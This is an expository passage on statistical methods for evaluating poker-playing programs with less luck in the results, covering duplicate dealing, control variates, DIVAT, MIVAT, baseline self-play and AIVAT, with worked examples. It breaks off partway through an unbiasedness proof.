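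When two teammates play the same cards from opposite seats, duplicate dealing measures their combined result. Davidson and colleagues analyzed a match of this kind in which the human team lost 779 ± 826 mbb/h over 1,000 hands per player. Duplication narrowed the interval to about ±618, which made the loss statistically significant. One player had roughly broken even (+40 ± 963) and the other had lost 1,598 ± 1,340, but duplication can't narrow either player's interval. Their own baseline method, a control variate built from a program's play against itself, can narrow both.

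The number of seatings grows quickly with more players. Three players can sit in six orders and six players in 720, so a full six-player duplicate with humans would need teams of 720. The International Federation of Poker instead held a team event with six players per team. The organizers used physical cards and had to shuffle 432 decks in advance to play 72 hands at each of six final tables. When someone turned over a card too early at one table, the hand no longer matched the others, and the organizers had to strike it from the results of all six tables.

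Full duplication can also increase the noise. In three-player limit hold'em, Davidson and colleagues found that it raised the standard error for five of nine programs, in one case by 40%. They suggest that using all six seating orders may not be the best way to combine the hands. The factor for blocks of correlated hands, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, supports this.

Over the six orders, a program holds each set of cards twice, with only its opponents trading places. Those two results tend to be positively correlated. Suppose their correlation is 0.6, and results with different cards have a correlation of −0.1. Three of the 15 pairs of results involve the same cards, so the average correlation is (3 × 0.6 − 12 × 0.1)/15 = 0.04, and the variance is 20% higher than for six independent hands. Using only three orders, in which the program holds each set of cards once, would make the variance 20% lower than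 for three independent hands.

### The 2016 seed error

Duplication relies on each deck appearing exactly twice. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, a software mistake repeated one sequence of cards many times, and the organizers announced a wrong result.

The leading programs were so close that the organizers ran extra matches to separate the top four. *ACPC 2016* (Waugh, 2016), a notice to the participants, reports that Waugh generated 64-bit seeds for these matches, but the dealing program was written for 32-bit seeds, which can't exceed about 4.3 billion. As a result, all the extra matches used the same sequence of cards. A member of the community noticed the error after the organizers had presented the results at a workshop.

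Waugh estimated that the matches between the top programs effectively amounted to a sample of two. The programs randomized their actions, so the extra matches still differed from one another and the chip totals could look normal. But every match shared the luck of that one sequence of cards, so playing more of them couldn't average it out.

Suppose the cards account for half the variance in match results and an evaluator plays 100 matches with the same cards. The results then differ only because of the players' random choices, so the calculated standard error is √(0.5/100), or 0.07 standard deviations of a single match. The true error is √(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 0.71, about ten times as large.

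The organizers replayed matches between the top four and then between the top two. Baby Tartanian8 came first, Slumbot second and Act1 third, and Waugh described the corrected order as statistically significant. The dealing program now gives an error message when a seed is too large.

An evaluator can catch this kind of mistake by having the dealer record every deck it uses, then counting the different decks before calculating an interval. 50,000 pairs should use 50,000 different decks, each appearing once in each seating. Checking the seeds is not enough, since Waugh's seeds could all have been different. Numbering the seeds consecutively is also safer than drawing them at random, because 50,000 random 32-bit seeds have about a 25% chance of including at least one repeat. A single repeat does little harm, but it makes the count harder to interpret.

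### Comparing two exploiters on the same deals

Shared decks also help when an evaluator wants to know which of two exploiters wins more from the same victim. Both play the victim with the same decks from the same seats, and the evaluator subtracts one result from the other for each deck. If the standard deviations are *s*₁ and *s*₂ and the correlation between the exploiters' results is *ρ*, the variance of the average difference over *n* decks is

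(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*ρs*₁*s*₂)/*n*

When two exploiters play the same cards, the correlation between their winnings has to be positive to reduce the variance of the difference. Good cards help both exploiters, so subtracting one's winnings from the other's removes the luck they share. With equal standard deviations, the number of hands needed is multiplied by 1 − *ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation. Detecting a difference of 50 mbb/h with 80% power took about 1.06 million independent hands per exploiter, and a correlation of 0.3 would reduce this to about 740,000. The confidence interval has to be calculated from the differences between paired results.

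Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows how large the gain can be outside games by comparing learned tax policies with and without a universal basic income in an economic simulation, using 22 shared seeds. Under one objective, the estimated effect on a measure of wealth inequality was −0.039. The confidence interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and from −0.097 to 0.018 without it. The correlations between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, much higher than we should expect from single poker hands. Two versions of one exploiter from the same training run might come closest to these correlations, because they make many of the same decisions. Sharma also warns that pairing increases variance if the correlation is negative.

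The evaluator can combine the two methods by letting each exploiter play every deck from both seats. This takes four hands per deck and produces one observation, the difference between the two exploiters' pair averages.

Variance can be reduced further when two agents play identically until late in the hand. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, compared two versions of a program that differed only in the last betting round, where one version calculated a new strategy during play. They kept only the hands in which both versions reached that round, because hands that end earlier add noise and contain no information about the difference between the versions.

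Ganzfried and Sandholm accepted any hand in which both versions reached the last round, even if the betting sequences differed. Requiring the same sequence in both runs would bias the comparison. In their example, one sequence leads to the last round 99% of the time and another 1% of the time. Both versions follow the rare sequence in only 0.01% of hands, so it would have almost no weight in the comparison, even if the new strategy makes its largest difference there.

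They played 600,000 hands against Hyperborean, of which 173,568 qualified, and 930,000 against Slumbot, of which 318,700 qualified. In the qualifying hands, the new version did better by 87 ± 50 mbb/h against Hyperborean and 29 ± 25 mbb/h against Slumbot. Ordinary duplicate scores from the same matches would not have shown a significant difference.

The proof that the filter is unbiased multiplies the two versions' probabilities of reaching the last round, which assumes independent runs, but runs that share decks are not independent. If each version reaches the last round 90% of the time with one deck and 50% with another, both reach it 81% and 25% of the time. The first deck then counts more than three times as much as the second, when it should count 1.8 times as much. An evaluator can avoid this by filtering each version separately, keeping its result if its own hand reached the last round,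 recording zero if not, and averaging over all hands. The hands replaced by zeros have the same expected result for both versions, so the difference between the averages stays unbiased.

### The luck of randomized actions

Duplicate dealing repeats the cards, but the players' choices can still vary at random. Suppose each player has put 10 big blinds into the pot, and the exploiter bluffs with its remaining 190. The exploiter wins 10 if the victim folds and loses 200 if the victim calls. If the victim calls half the time with the cards it holds, the result of this one decision has a standard deviation of 105 big blinds. When the agents replay the deck, they make new random choices, which are as likely to add to the earlier luck as to offset it.

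Duplication can remove at most the share of the variance that comes from the deck. Let *q* be that share, and suppose it is the same in both seats. Once the deck is fixed, the random choices in the two runs are independent, so only the deck's share can be correlated. The correlation *r* between the two results therefore can't fall below −*q*, and at least 1 − *q* of the variance remains.

Goodman and colleagues' results show this limit for identical agents whose search involves random sampling. They played 1,000 games with each of 200 seeds and calculated how mirrored games would change the variance of a win-or-lose result. In poker, the variance fell from 0.249 to 0.113, so about 45% of the original variance came from the agents' own randomness. In the ten other games, including Hearts and Stratego, it fell by at most 18%.

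Poker players need to randomize, so they can't avoid this noise. Burch and colleagues consider the failure to deal with it an important shortcoming of the methods that preceded AIVAT, including duplicate dealing.

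## Control variates: subtracting the luck of the cards

An evaluator can also remove luck without replaying any cards, by measuring how lucky the exploiter was in each hand and subtracting that amount from its winnings. This works even for hands that won't be replayed, such as those from a match against a human professional. The measure of luck must average zero, or subtracting it would also change the average result.

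### The general formula

Let *X* be the exploiter's result in one hand, and let *W* be another number from the same hand whose long-run average, μ, the evaluator knows. *W* is the control variate. A crude example is the number of aces among the exploiter's two private cards, which averages 2 × 4/52, or about 0.15. The corrected result is

*X* − *c*(*W* − μ)

where the constant *c* sets how much to subtract for each unit of luck. Since *W* − μ averages zero, the corrected result has the same average as *X*, whatever value of *c* the evaluator fixes in advance. Its variance is

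Var(*X*) − 2*c* Cov(*X*, *W*) + *c*² Var(*W*)

Here Cov(*X*, *W*) is the covariance, which equals the correlation ρ between *X* and *W* times their two standard deviations. As *c* changes, the variance traces a parabola, with its lowest point where the slope, −2 Cov(*X*, *W*) + 2*c* Var(*W*), is zero. The best constant is therefore

*c* = Cov(*X*, *W*)/Var(*W*)

Putting this back into the variance leaves Var(*X*) − Cov(*X*, *W*)²/Var(*W*), which equals

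(1 − ρ²) Var(*X*)

The benefit depends on the size of the correlation, not its sign. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of hands needed by a quarter, or narrows the interval by only 13% for the same number of hands. Halving the interval requires a correlation of 0.87.

Evaluators rarely know the best *c*, so they estimate it from data. Estimating it from the hands under evaluation introduces a slight bias, because the estimate then depends on the same luck that it multiplies. Davidson (2014), in *The Baseline Approach to Agent Evaluation*, notes that this bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The standard error shrinks more slowly, as 1/√*n*, so the bias soon becomes negligible by comparison. Estimating *c* from separate hands removes the bias, as White (2010) shows in *A General Framework for Reducing Variance in Agent Evaluation*.

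### Correcting after each chance event

A count of aces leaves out most of the luck in a hand. The flop may ruin a pair of aces, and a good river card matters more in a large pot than in a small one. A value function, *V*, accounts for such things. It estimates the exploiter's final winnings from any position, which includes the cards and the bets so far.

Zinkevich and colleagues showed how to turn any value function into a control variate whose average is zero. Before each chance event, the evaluator takes the guesses for all the cards that could come next and averages them, weighted by their probabilities. Once the card has arrived, the evaluator adds a correction to the exploiter's result:

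correction = (average guess before the card) − (guess after the card)

A lucky card raises the guess, so the correction is negative and offsets the luck. In the proof that the corrections average zero, *h* is the position before the card, *p*(*e*) is the probability of card *e*, and *V*(*he*) is the guess after it. The average of these guesses over all possible cards is *Q*(*h*) = Σ *p*(*e*)*V*(*he*).

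1. From position *h*, the correction averages Σ *p*(*e*)[*Q*(*h*) − *V*(*he*)].
2. The probabilities add up to 1, so this equals *Q*(*h*) − Σ *p*(*e*)*V*(*he*) = *Q*(*h*) − *Q*(*h*) = 0.
3. This holds at every position where a card can come, so the sum of the corrections over a hand also averages zero.

The proof holds even if the guesses are poor, as long as the evaluator fixes them in advance. A value function fitted to the hands under evaluation can introduce bias. The proof also assumes nothing about how the players act, so the corrections still average zero when an exploiter learns during the match. The evaluator needs the true probabilities of the cards and a complete record of the hand, including the cards that players folded.

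Better guesses remove more noise. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the best value function gives the true average result from each position under the strategies the two players actually use. When only the chance probabilities are known, no estimator that is unbiased for all possible players has a lower variance than the one that uses this function. They also proved that the variance is close to this minimum if the guesses are close to the true values in the positions that occur most often.

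The true value is easy to compute in the common case where both players are all-in, because no decisions remain and only the chance of winning matters. If the exploiter has an 80% chance of winning 200 big blinds and a 20% chance of losing 200, its average result is 120, so the evaluator records 120 whichever player wins. Poker players call this all-in equity, and Davidson applied it to all his no-limit data before testing other methods. It removes the luck of the cards dealt after the all-in bet, but not the luck of having held the stronger hand in such a large pot.

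The corrections don't remove the value of the seat either, because they replace each deal with an average deal, which may still favor the dealer. The players therefore still have to alternate seats.

### A game with two cards

In a toy example, the exploiter receives a High or a Low card with equal chance and always bets. The victim can't see the card, and calls or folds with equal chance. The exploiter wins 5 chips when called with High, loses 3 when called with Low, and wins 1 when the victim folds.

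Suppose the evaluator guesses that High is worth +2 and Low −2. The average guess before the deal is zero, so the correction is −2 after High and +2 after Low. The last column of the table shows the result if the evaluator mixes up the signs.

| Card and response | Chips won | Corrected | Corrected, signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, call | +5 | +3 | +7 |
| High, fold | +1 | −1 | +3 |
| Low, call | −3 | −1 | −5 |
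| Low, fold | +1 | +3 | −1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 8 | 4 | 20 |

All four outcomes are equally likely, and the mean is 1 in every column. The sensible guesses halve the number of hands needed for a given precision, while the reversed ones multiply it by 2.5. A bad value function therefore widens the interval without shifting its center.

More generally, guesses of +*g* and −*g* give a variance of 4 + (2 − *g*)². Any *g* between 0 and 4 gives a lower variance than no correction, so the evaluator can be quite inaccurate and still help. The true average results are +3 with High and −1 with Low. Using those as the guesses gives the same corrections as +2 and −2, because only the difference between the two guesses matters.

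The general formula gives the same result. With *W* equal to +2 for High and −2 for Low, the covariance with the result is 4 and the variance of *W* is 4, so the best *c* is 1. The squared correlation is 16/(8 × 4), or one half, which leaves half of the original variance. If the signs of *W* were reversed, the best *c* would be −1, so an evaluator who estimated *c* from earlier hands would find and correct the mistake.

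The remaining variance of 4 comes entirely from the victim's random choice between calling and folding. AIVAT can also correct for that choice if the evaluator knows the victim's strategy.

### Luck adjustment in backgammon

Backgammon programs used these corrections years before poker researchers did. The game's only chance comes from dice, and neither player has hidden information. Fredrik Dahl's program JellyFish 2.0, released in early 1996, applied the corrections to rollouts, in which a program plays both sides from one position many times to estimate its value. Montgomery (2000) wrote in *Variance Reduction* that a rollout of 100 corrected games might well be as accurate as one of 2,500 ordinary games. That would leave 4% of the variance, which implies a correlation of 0.98 between the measured luck and the result. GNU Backgammon also cancels luck using the change in its evaluation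 from one turn to the next.

Zare (2000) used the same idea to compare players. A game's result minus the value of the starting position equals net luck plus net skill, so subtracting an estimate of the luck leaves an estimate of the skill. He tried it on a game that JellyFish won against another program, Snowie, scoring a win as +1 and a loss as −1. A double six near the end raised the estimated value of JellyFish's position from 0.451 to 0.932, a gain of 0.481 that counts as luck. Luck totaled 0.865 over the whole game, leaving 0.135 for skill.

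Even that figure was probably too high. In Snowie's most careful analysis of the moves, JellyFish made more errors than Snowie, although this measure is biased because it counts the moves Snowie prefers as perfect. Zare commented that he had performed variance reduction, "not variance elimination".

He also explains the corrections as side bets. Before each roll, the players bet against their own luck at fair odds, which makes their winnings steadier without changing the average.

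The bets have to be fair, and Snowie's built-in measure of luck did not guarantee this because it compared the evaluation after a roll with a separate evaluation before it. In Zare's example, Snowie values a position at 0.2, but half of the rolls lead to positions it values at +1 and the other half to −1. The measured luck is then +0.8 or −1.2, which averages −0.2. Subtracting it would add 0.2, on average, to the player's apparent skill whenever the position came up. The remedy is to replace 0.2 with the average over the possible rolls, here zero, as *Q*(*h*) does in the proof.

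### DIVAT: a reference strategy for limit poker

Valuing a poker position is harder, because its value depends on how both players will bet. For two-player limit hold'em, Billings and Kan wrote a simple reference strategy that bets strong hands, folds weak ones and never bluffs. They defined a position's value as the average result if both players follow this strategy from there on. The method is called DIVAT, short for Darse's Ignorant Value Assessment Tool, after Darse Billings.

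The reference strategy ranks each hand against all the hands an opponent could hold. On the river, it makes the first bet with any hand that ranks above 64% of them. It folds to a bet if the rank is below

bet/(pot + bet)

With 8 small bets in the pot and a bet of 2, the strategy folds the weakest 20% of hands. On the flop and the turn, it adds a margin to this threshold, chosen with the help of simulations. It bets too honestly to do well against a competent opponent, but it only has to supply reasonable guesses.

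Billings and Kan illustrate the method with a hand in which Alfred has the ace and king of clubs and Betty has the seven and six of hearts. Alfred makes a pair of kings on the flop, and before the river, 40 of the 44 possible cards would win him the pot. The river is the four of hearts, which gives Betty a straight, and she wins 11 small bets.

DIVAT nevertheless puts Alfred ahead by 1.19 small bets. Betty's call on the turn accounts for 0.64 of this, because the reference strategy would have folded her hand. Alfred gains another 0.52 by checking on the flop and then raising Betty's bet, and 0.03 by re-raising before the flop. Neither player gains on the river, where the reference strategy would have put the same number of chips into the pot. Adding up these gains and losses from decisions gives the same answer as subtracting the luck of the cards from the result, apart from the constant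 value of the seat.

An earlier tool from the same group compared each decision with the best decision for a player who could see all the cards. By that standard, Alfred should have checked the river and folded to a bet, although he could not have known he was beaten. Billings and Kan found this measure biased in favor of cautious players, who reach the river with middling hands less often and so have fewer chances to make such "mistakes".

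DIVAT reduced the variance by a factor of 6.3 when the program PsOpti4 played itself, so the same precision took less than a sixth of the hands. The factor was 7.5 in a match between a human expert and an earlier version of the program. It was only 4.3 when the learning exploiter Vexbot played PsOpti4, but that was enough to establish that Vexbot had an advantage, which its chip winnings had left in doubt. Vexbot's corrected winnings averaged 0.031 small bets per hand over the 300,000 hands, more than six standard errors above zero.

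Exploiters don't always reduce the benefit. Zinkevich and colleagues tested DIVAT on 10,000 hands in which an expert played a fixed strategy he already knew would beat the program. The standard deviation fell from 5.5 small bets to 2.0, which cut the number of hands needed by a factor of 7.2. About 100 hands were enough to rule out a break-even result, compared with about 800 using chips alone. Vexbot's play ranges from very passive to wildly aggressive, so the reference strategy may have been a worse guide to the size of its pots, but neither paper tests this explanation.

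The choice of reference strategy made little difference to the estimated averages. In the human expert's match, the chip count gave a win of 0.048 small bets per hand and DIVAT gave 0.011. The DIVAT figure stayed between 0.0105 and 0.0134 when the reference strategy was looser, tighter, more aggressive or more conservative on the turn. The match's 7,030 hands were still too few to show who was better, because the 95% intervals were about ±0.135 for chips and ±0.049 for DIVAT.

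DIVAT also removes much of the same luck as duplicate dealing. When PsOpti4 played its successor PsOpti6, averaging the two plays of each deal reduced the variance by a factor of 8.4. Averaging two independent hands would have reduced it by a factor of 2, so the correlation within pairs was about −0.76, much stronger than in the no-limit matches that Davidson and colleagues studied. DIVAT alone reduced the variance by a factor of 6.05 per hand, or 12.1 for the average of two independent hands, and DIVAT with duplicate dealing reduced it by a factor of 16.25. Adding duplicate dealing to DIVAT therefore reduced the remaining variance by only about a quarter, because DIVAT had already removed most of the luck of the cards.

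### MIVAT: learning the value function

A hand-written strategy for limit poker is no use in other games. *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling, 2009) replaced it with a value function learned from past hands. The method, MIVAT (for Informed Value Assessment Tool), describes each position with a few numbers, or features. These include each player's chance of beating a random hand and the chance of winning if nobody folds, each multiplied by the pot size. The value function is a weighted sum of the features and their products.

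The learning step uses the control variate formula with several controls at once. For each training hand, the evaluator takes every feature and adds up how far it moved above or below its expected value at each chance event. Each total averages zero, so each is a control variate. The best weights are those of an ordinary linear regression of the results on these totals:

weights = (covariance matrix of the totals)⁻¹ × (covariances of the totals with the result)

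These weights minimize the variance of the corrected results, not the error in predicting winnings. White gives an example in which a player wins 4 with a king and loses 1 with a queen, and the only feature is 2 for a king and −1 for a queen. The average feature is 0.5, so the luck total is +1.5 or −1.5. A weight of 5/3 corrects both results to 1.5, which removes all the variance. The weight that best predicts winnings is 9/5, which leaves corrected results of 1.3 and 1.7. The difference was modest in real poker, where minimizing the variance gave a standard deviation of 2.11 small bets in two-player limit, compared with 2.35 for predicting winnings.

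White and Bowling trained the two-player versions on 450,000 hands and tested them on 50,000 others. In limit hold'em, hands between a strong program and human players had a standard deviation of 5.67. MIVAT reduced it to 2.39, nearly as low as DIVAT's 2.24, and to 2.22 when DIVAT's value was one of the features. Training on hands from similar players helped a little more. A version trained on matches between programs and humans reduced it to 2.17, while one trained on matches between programs reduced it to 2.25.

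The gains were smaller in no-limit, where MIVAT lowered the standard deviation from 42.3 to 32.4. White later reduced a standard deviation of 44.2 to 31.4 by using products of three features and separate value functions for different pot sizes. White and Bowling suggest that the strategies themselves may be noisier in no-limit, or that the features leave out something important about the betting.

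White also tested a version for limit matches in which the evaluator sees only one player's cards, as happens when the opponent folds without showing. The standard deviation fell from 5.61 to 4.61, a much smaller reduction than with both hands visible.

### The baseline method: self-play on the same cards

Davidson and colleagues avoid value functions. They take any available program, let it play itself with the cards from each hand of the match, and use its result from the exploiter's seat as the control variate *W*. If the program wins a lot with those cards, the exploiter was probably lucky to get them. David Wolfe had already done something similar in blackjack, comparing players' results with those of a near-perfect strategy on the same cards. White and Bowling report that this could reduce the standard deviation 50-fold. Unlike a blackjack dealer, though, a poker opponent doesn't follow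 fixed rules.

The average of *W* is zero if one player's gain is the other's loss, each player is equally likely to get each seat and each set of cards, and the program's results depend only on the cards. Davidson and colleagues let the program play each hand 50 times and averaged the results, because its random choices would otherwise add noise to *W* and weaken the correlation. When a hand ends before all the public cards are out, Davidson's later version deals the missing cards at random many times and averages the results.

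Davidson points out that this is easier to set up than DIVAT, because a baseline program only has to play its own game, while DIVAT's reference strategy has to act sensibly in every position the players reach, including ones it would never have reached itself. The drawback is that *W* contains no information about how the evaluated players bet, so it is the same whether a lucky river card came in a huge pot or a tiny one.

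The method is especially useful for matches against people. In the duplicate match against two human teammates, it narrowed the individual confidence intervals from ±963 and ±1,340 mbb/h to about ±791 and ±1,092 mbb/h.

### The gains in different poker games

The table compares the three methods. The last column gives the share of hands that an evaluator would still need to match the precision of chip counts. The matches and players differ between studies, so small differences between rows mean little.

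| Method | Game | Reduction in standard deviation | Hands still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVAT | Two-player limit | 52–63% | 13–23% |
| MIVAT | Two-player limit | 53–58% | 18–22% |
| MIVAT | Two-player no-limit | 23–29% | 50–59% |
| MIVAT | Three-player limit | 37% | 40% |
| MIVAT | Six-player limit | 18–25% | 56–67% |
| Baseline | Three-player limit | 22–50% | 25–61% |
| Baseline | Two-player no-limit, programs | 1–20% | 64–99% |
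| Baseline | Two-player no-limit, against humans | 18–35% | 42–68% |

In three-player limit, the baseline method narrowed the intervals for all nine programs, including the five for which full duplicate dealing had widened them. In two-player no-limit matches between programs, it usually did slightly worse than duplicate dealing. Even with three control programs combined, the median reduction was 7%, compared with 9% for duplicate dealing. Combining the programs never added more than one percentage point over the best single program, because their results with the same cards were so similar.

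A no-limit evaluation that would take 260,000 hands with chip counts would take 130,000 to 152,000 with MIVAT and 167,000 to 257,000 with the baseline method. Evaluating an exploiter with the baseline method may well take a number near the upper end of that range, since an exploiter makes the victim play pots that a program would rarely play against itself. In the five matches that the program player kappa lost, by 334 to 4,955 mbb/h, the three baselines together reduced the standard error by less than 2%.

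## AIVAT: correcting for players' choices and hidden cards

After correcting for the cards, the estimate still depends on luck in the players' own random choices. AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, corrects for these choices and averages over the cards a player could have held. Using it requires knowing at least one player's strategy, meaning the probability of each action with any cards that player might hold. In no-limit hold'em, AIVAT reduced the number of hands needed for an interval of ±50 mbb/h from about 260,000 to 25,000.

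### Imaginary observations

The averaging method is older than AIVAT. Suppose each player has put 10 big blinds into the pot by the river. The exploiter bets another 10, and the victim calls and wins. The exploiter has lost 20 big blinds, but it would have made the same bet with some other cards. The victim can't see the exploiter's cards, so it would have been just as likely to call. Bowling, Johanson and colleagues (2008), in *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling*, therefore average the result over all the cards the exploiter could have held. Later papers call the extra hands in this average "imaginary observations".

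The average must weight each holding by how often the exploiter would have played it this way. Suppose the exploiter was equally likely to have strong, middling or weak cards, and that it always bets the strong ones, never bets the middling ones and bluffs with the weak ones half the time. The weights are then 1, 0 and 0.5, so when it bets, it has strong cards two thirds of the time and weak cards one third. If it would have won 20 big blinds with the strong cards and lost 20 with the weak ones, the average is ⅔ × 20 − ⅓ × 20, or about 6.7. The evaluator records a win of 6.7 big blinds whether the exploiter actually had the strong cards or the weak ones.

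This calculation never uses the probability that the victim calls. To see why, let *z* be a finished hand, including all cards and actions. Its probability is *p*(*z*)*q*(*z*), where *p*(*z*) multiplies the probabilities of the cards and of the exploiter's actions, and *q*(*z*) multiplies the probabilities of the victim's actions. Let *W* be the group of finished hands that differ from the observed one only in the exploiter's hidden cards. The victim sees the same thing in all of them, so *q* is the same for the whole group. Given that play ended somewhere in *W*, the probability of one particular hand *z* is

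*p*(*z*)*q*/Σ *p*(*z′*)*q* = *p*(*z*)/Σ *p*(*z′*)

where *z′* runs over all the hands in *W*. The victim's part, *q*, cancels. With *v*(*z′*) for the exploiter's winnings in hand *z′*, the estimate is

Σ *p*(*z′*)*v*(*z′*)/Σ *p*(*z′*)

This is the exploiter's average result given that play ended in *W*. Hands end in each group with the correct probability, so averaging these results over many hands gives an unbiased estimate of the exploiter's true average. An evaluator who knows the victim's strategy can average over the victim's hidden cards in the same way.

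Averaging over hidden cards does little by itself, because much of the luck is in the public cards and the opponent's cards, which stay the same in every imaginary hand. Bowling and colleagues tested it on a million hands of limit hold'em between two programs, S2298 and PsOpti4. It reduced the standard deviation from 5.10 small bets to 4.21, so the same precision requires about a third fewer hands. DIVAT, which corrects for the luck of the cards with a hand-written reference strategy, reduced it to 1.94.

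The evaluator can also imagine that the player ended the hand earlier. At every point where S2298 could have folded, Bowling and colleagues added the hand in which it did, weighted by the probability of folding. This didn't help on its own, but combined with hidden-card averaging and a simplified version of DIVAT, it reduced the standard deviation to 1.78, which cuts the number of hands an evaluator needs to 12% of the original number.

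The same weights can score a strategy that never played. The evaluator keeps the recorded hands but uses the new strategy's probabilities in the numerator. When Bowling and colleagues used S2298's hands to estimate the winnings of another program, CFR8, reweighting each result alone gave a standard deviation of 62.5 small bets. Averaging over hidden cards reduced this to 8.5, and the full combination reduced it to 2.5, half the standard deviation from counting chips for a program that really played. In principle, an evaluator could compare several exploiters this way using one set of games. However, the strategy that played must sometimes take every action that the new one might take, so the hands of an exploiter that never randomizes are poorly suited to evaluating other strategies.

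Averaging over hidden cards also requires a complete record. If the opponent folds without showing, the evaluator can't tell which cards the player could not have held, and the estimate may be biased. In Bowling and colleagues' test with folded cards hidden, the bias was 0.005 ± 0.013 small bets per hand, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Removing the last of the luck in the High/Low game

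In the High/Low game, correcting for the exploiter's card reduced the variance from 8 to 4. The remaining variance came from the victim's choice between calling and folding, which are equally likely.

An evaluator who knows the victim's strategy can treat that choice like another card. With High, the exploiter wins 5 chips if the victim calls and 1 if it folds, an average of 3. A call is therefore 2 chips of good luck, and the correction is −2. With Low, the exploiter loses 3 chips if the victim calls and wins 1 if it folds, an average of −1. A call is then 2 chips of bad luck, and the correction is +2.

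| Card and response | Chips won | After correcting for the card | Correction for the response | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, call | +5 | +3 | −2 | 1 |
| High, fold | +1 | −1 | +2 | 1 |
| Low, call | −3 | −1 | +2 | 1 |
| Low, fold | +1 | +3 | −2 | 1 |

Every hand now gives exactly the true average, so one hand is enough.

Now suppose the evaluator knows only the exploiter's strategy and averages over the exploiter's hidden card. The average is (5 − 3)/2 = 1 after a call and also 1 after a fold. This removes all the variance too, without any corrections, but only because the victim loses the same amount on average whether it calls or folds.

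If High won 7 chips after a call instead of 5, the victim would lose 2 chips on average by calling and still lose 1 by folding. The exploiter's true average would be 1.5, and the evaluator would record 2 or 1 depending on the victim's choice. The variance would be 0.25, far below the 12.75 for chips won. To remove the remaining variance, the evaluator would have to know how often the victim calls.

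Perfect players are in the first situation. In an equilibrium, a player who randomizes between two actions does equally well with both, because otherwise it would always choose the better one. Its random choices make no difference once the evaluator has averaged over the other player's hidden cards. Exploiters look for positions where some of the victim's choices are mistakes, and in those positions the victim's random choices do affect the average result.

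### The formula

AIVAT starts from the average over hidden cards and adds a correction for each event whose probability the evaluator knows. The formula uses these symbols:

- *h* is a history, meaning all the cards and actions up to some point in a hand, including hidden cards.
- The known participants are chance and every player whose strategy the evaluator knows.
- *p*(*h*) multiplies the probabilities of everything the known participants did in *h*, and *q*(*h*) does the same for the other players. The probability of *h* is *p*(*h*)*q*(*h*).
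- *H* is a group of histories in which a known participant is about to act and which the other players can't tell apart.
- *e* is any event that could come next, either a card or an action, and *b* is the one that did.
- *V*(*he*) is a guess at the exploiter's average result after event *e* follows history *h*.

For each group that the hand passed through, the evaluator computes two averages:

before = Σ *p*(*he*)*V*(*he*)/Σ *p*(*h*)

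after = Σ *p*(*hb*)*V*(*hb*)/Σ *p*(*hb*)

All the sums run over the histories in *H*, and the top of the first fraction also runs over all possible events *e*. The correction is "before" minus "after", just as in MIVAT, except that both are now averages over the hidden cards that the known players could have held. The full estimate is

AIVAT = Σ *p*(*z′*)*v*(*z′*)/Σ *p*(*z′*) + sum of (before − after) over all groups the hand passed through

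Burch and colleagues set three conditions on the groups:

1. All the histories in a group must have the same *q*, whatever strategies the unknown players use.
2. No history in a group may lead to another in the same group, so a hand passes through each group at most once.
3. The histories in a group share one list of possible events. If an event can't follow one of them, it has probability zero there.

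This is easy in poker because players bet in public. The evaluator can group histories with the same betting, the same public cards and the same unknown players' hidden cards.

The finished hands in the first term must meet a similar condition. If a known player acted in any of them, it must have acted in all of them, and its last decision must belong to the same group *H* each time. Otherwise the first term could include outcomes that the corrections already cover, such as an earlier fold. Counting those outcomes twice would add noise, though the estimate would stay unbiased.

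When the evaluator knows no player's strategy, chance is the only known participant and AIVAT reduces to MIVAT.

### One hand of Leduc, step by step

Burch and colleagues illustrate the method with a hand of Leduc, the toy game with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Player 1 has the queen of spades and player 2 the king of spades. Both check, and the public card is the jack of hearts. Player 1 checks again, player 2 bets 4 chips, and player 1 calls and loses 5 chips, including the ante.

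Suppose the evaluator knows player 1's strategy. Player 1 could have held the other jack, either queen or the other king. The jack would have made a pair and won, and the king would have tied. The table uses made-up probabilities. Its second column shows the probability that player 1 would have checked twice with each card. The later columns divide that probability among the possible responses to the bet, with the result or guess for player 1 in brackets.

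| Player 1's card | Reaches this decision | Calls | Folds | Raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 0.4 | 0.3 (+5) | 0 | 0.1 (+7) |
| Queen of spades | 0.5 | 0.3 (−5) | 0.2 (−1) | 0 |
| Queen of hearts | 0.5 | 0.3 (−5) | 0.2 (−1) | 0 |
| King | 0.6 | 0.6 (0) | 0 | 0 |

The first term of the formula averages the "Calls" column:

(0.3 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × 0)/1.5 = −1

The loss of 5 chips has become a loss of 1. Next comes the correction for player 1's choice to call. The average after the call is −1, and the average before it includes folding and raising:

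(−1.5 − 0.4 + 0.7)/2 = −0.6

The correction is −0.6 − (−1) = +0.4, which brings the estimate to −0.6. That is player 1's average result from the moment before it chose, so the estimate no longer includes the luck of that choice.

The evaluator makes the same kind of correction for player 1's two checks, the public jack and the deal of the king to player 2. It makes none for player 2's check and bet, because the evaluator doesn't know how likely they were. Burch and colleagues also treat the seat assignment as a coin toss and correct for it, so the value of the seat adds no noise.

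AIVAT corrects for the public jack differently than MIVAT with imaginary observations would. Before the jack of hearts appeared, player 1 could have been holding it, so AIVAT includes that possibility in the "before" average. MIVAT with imaginary observations would leave that possibility out, because it considers only cards that fit the finished hand.

If the guesses were perfect and both strategies were fully known, the corrected estimate would equal the expected winnings at the start of the hand. It would then be the same for every hand and have no variance.

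### Why the estimate is unbiased

The first term is unbiased for the reason already given, so we still need to show that each correction averages to zero. The full probability of a history *h* is *P*(*h*) = *p*(*h*)*q*(*h*).

1. All histories in *H* have the same *q*, and it doesn't change when a known participant acts. Multiplying the top and bottom of both fractions by *q* therefore replaces every *p* with *P* and leaves the fractions unchanged.
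2. A hand passes through *H* with probability Σ *P*(*h*), and "before" is the same number whenever it does. Its contribution to the overall average is Σ *P*(*h*) × before, which equals Σ *P*(*he*)*V*(*he*), summed over all histories in *H* and all events.
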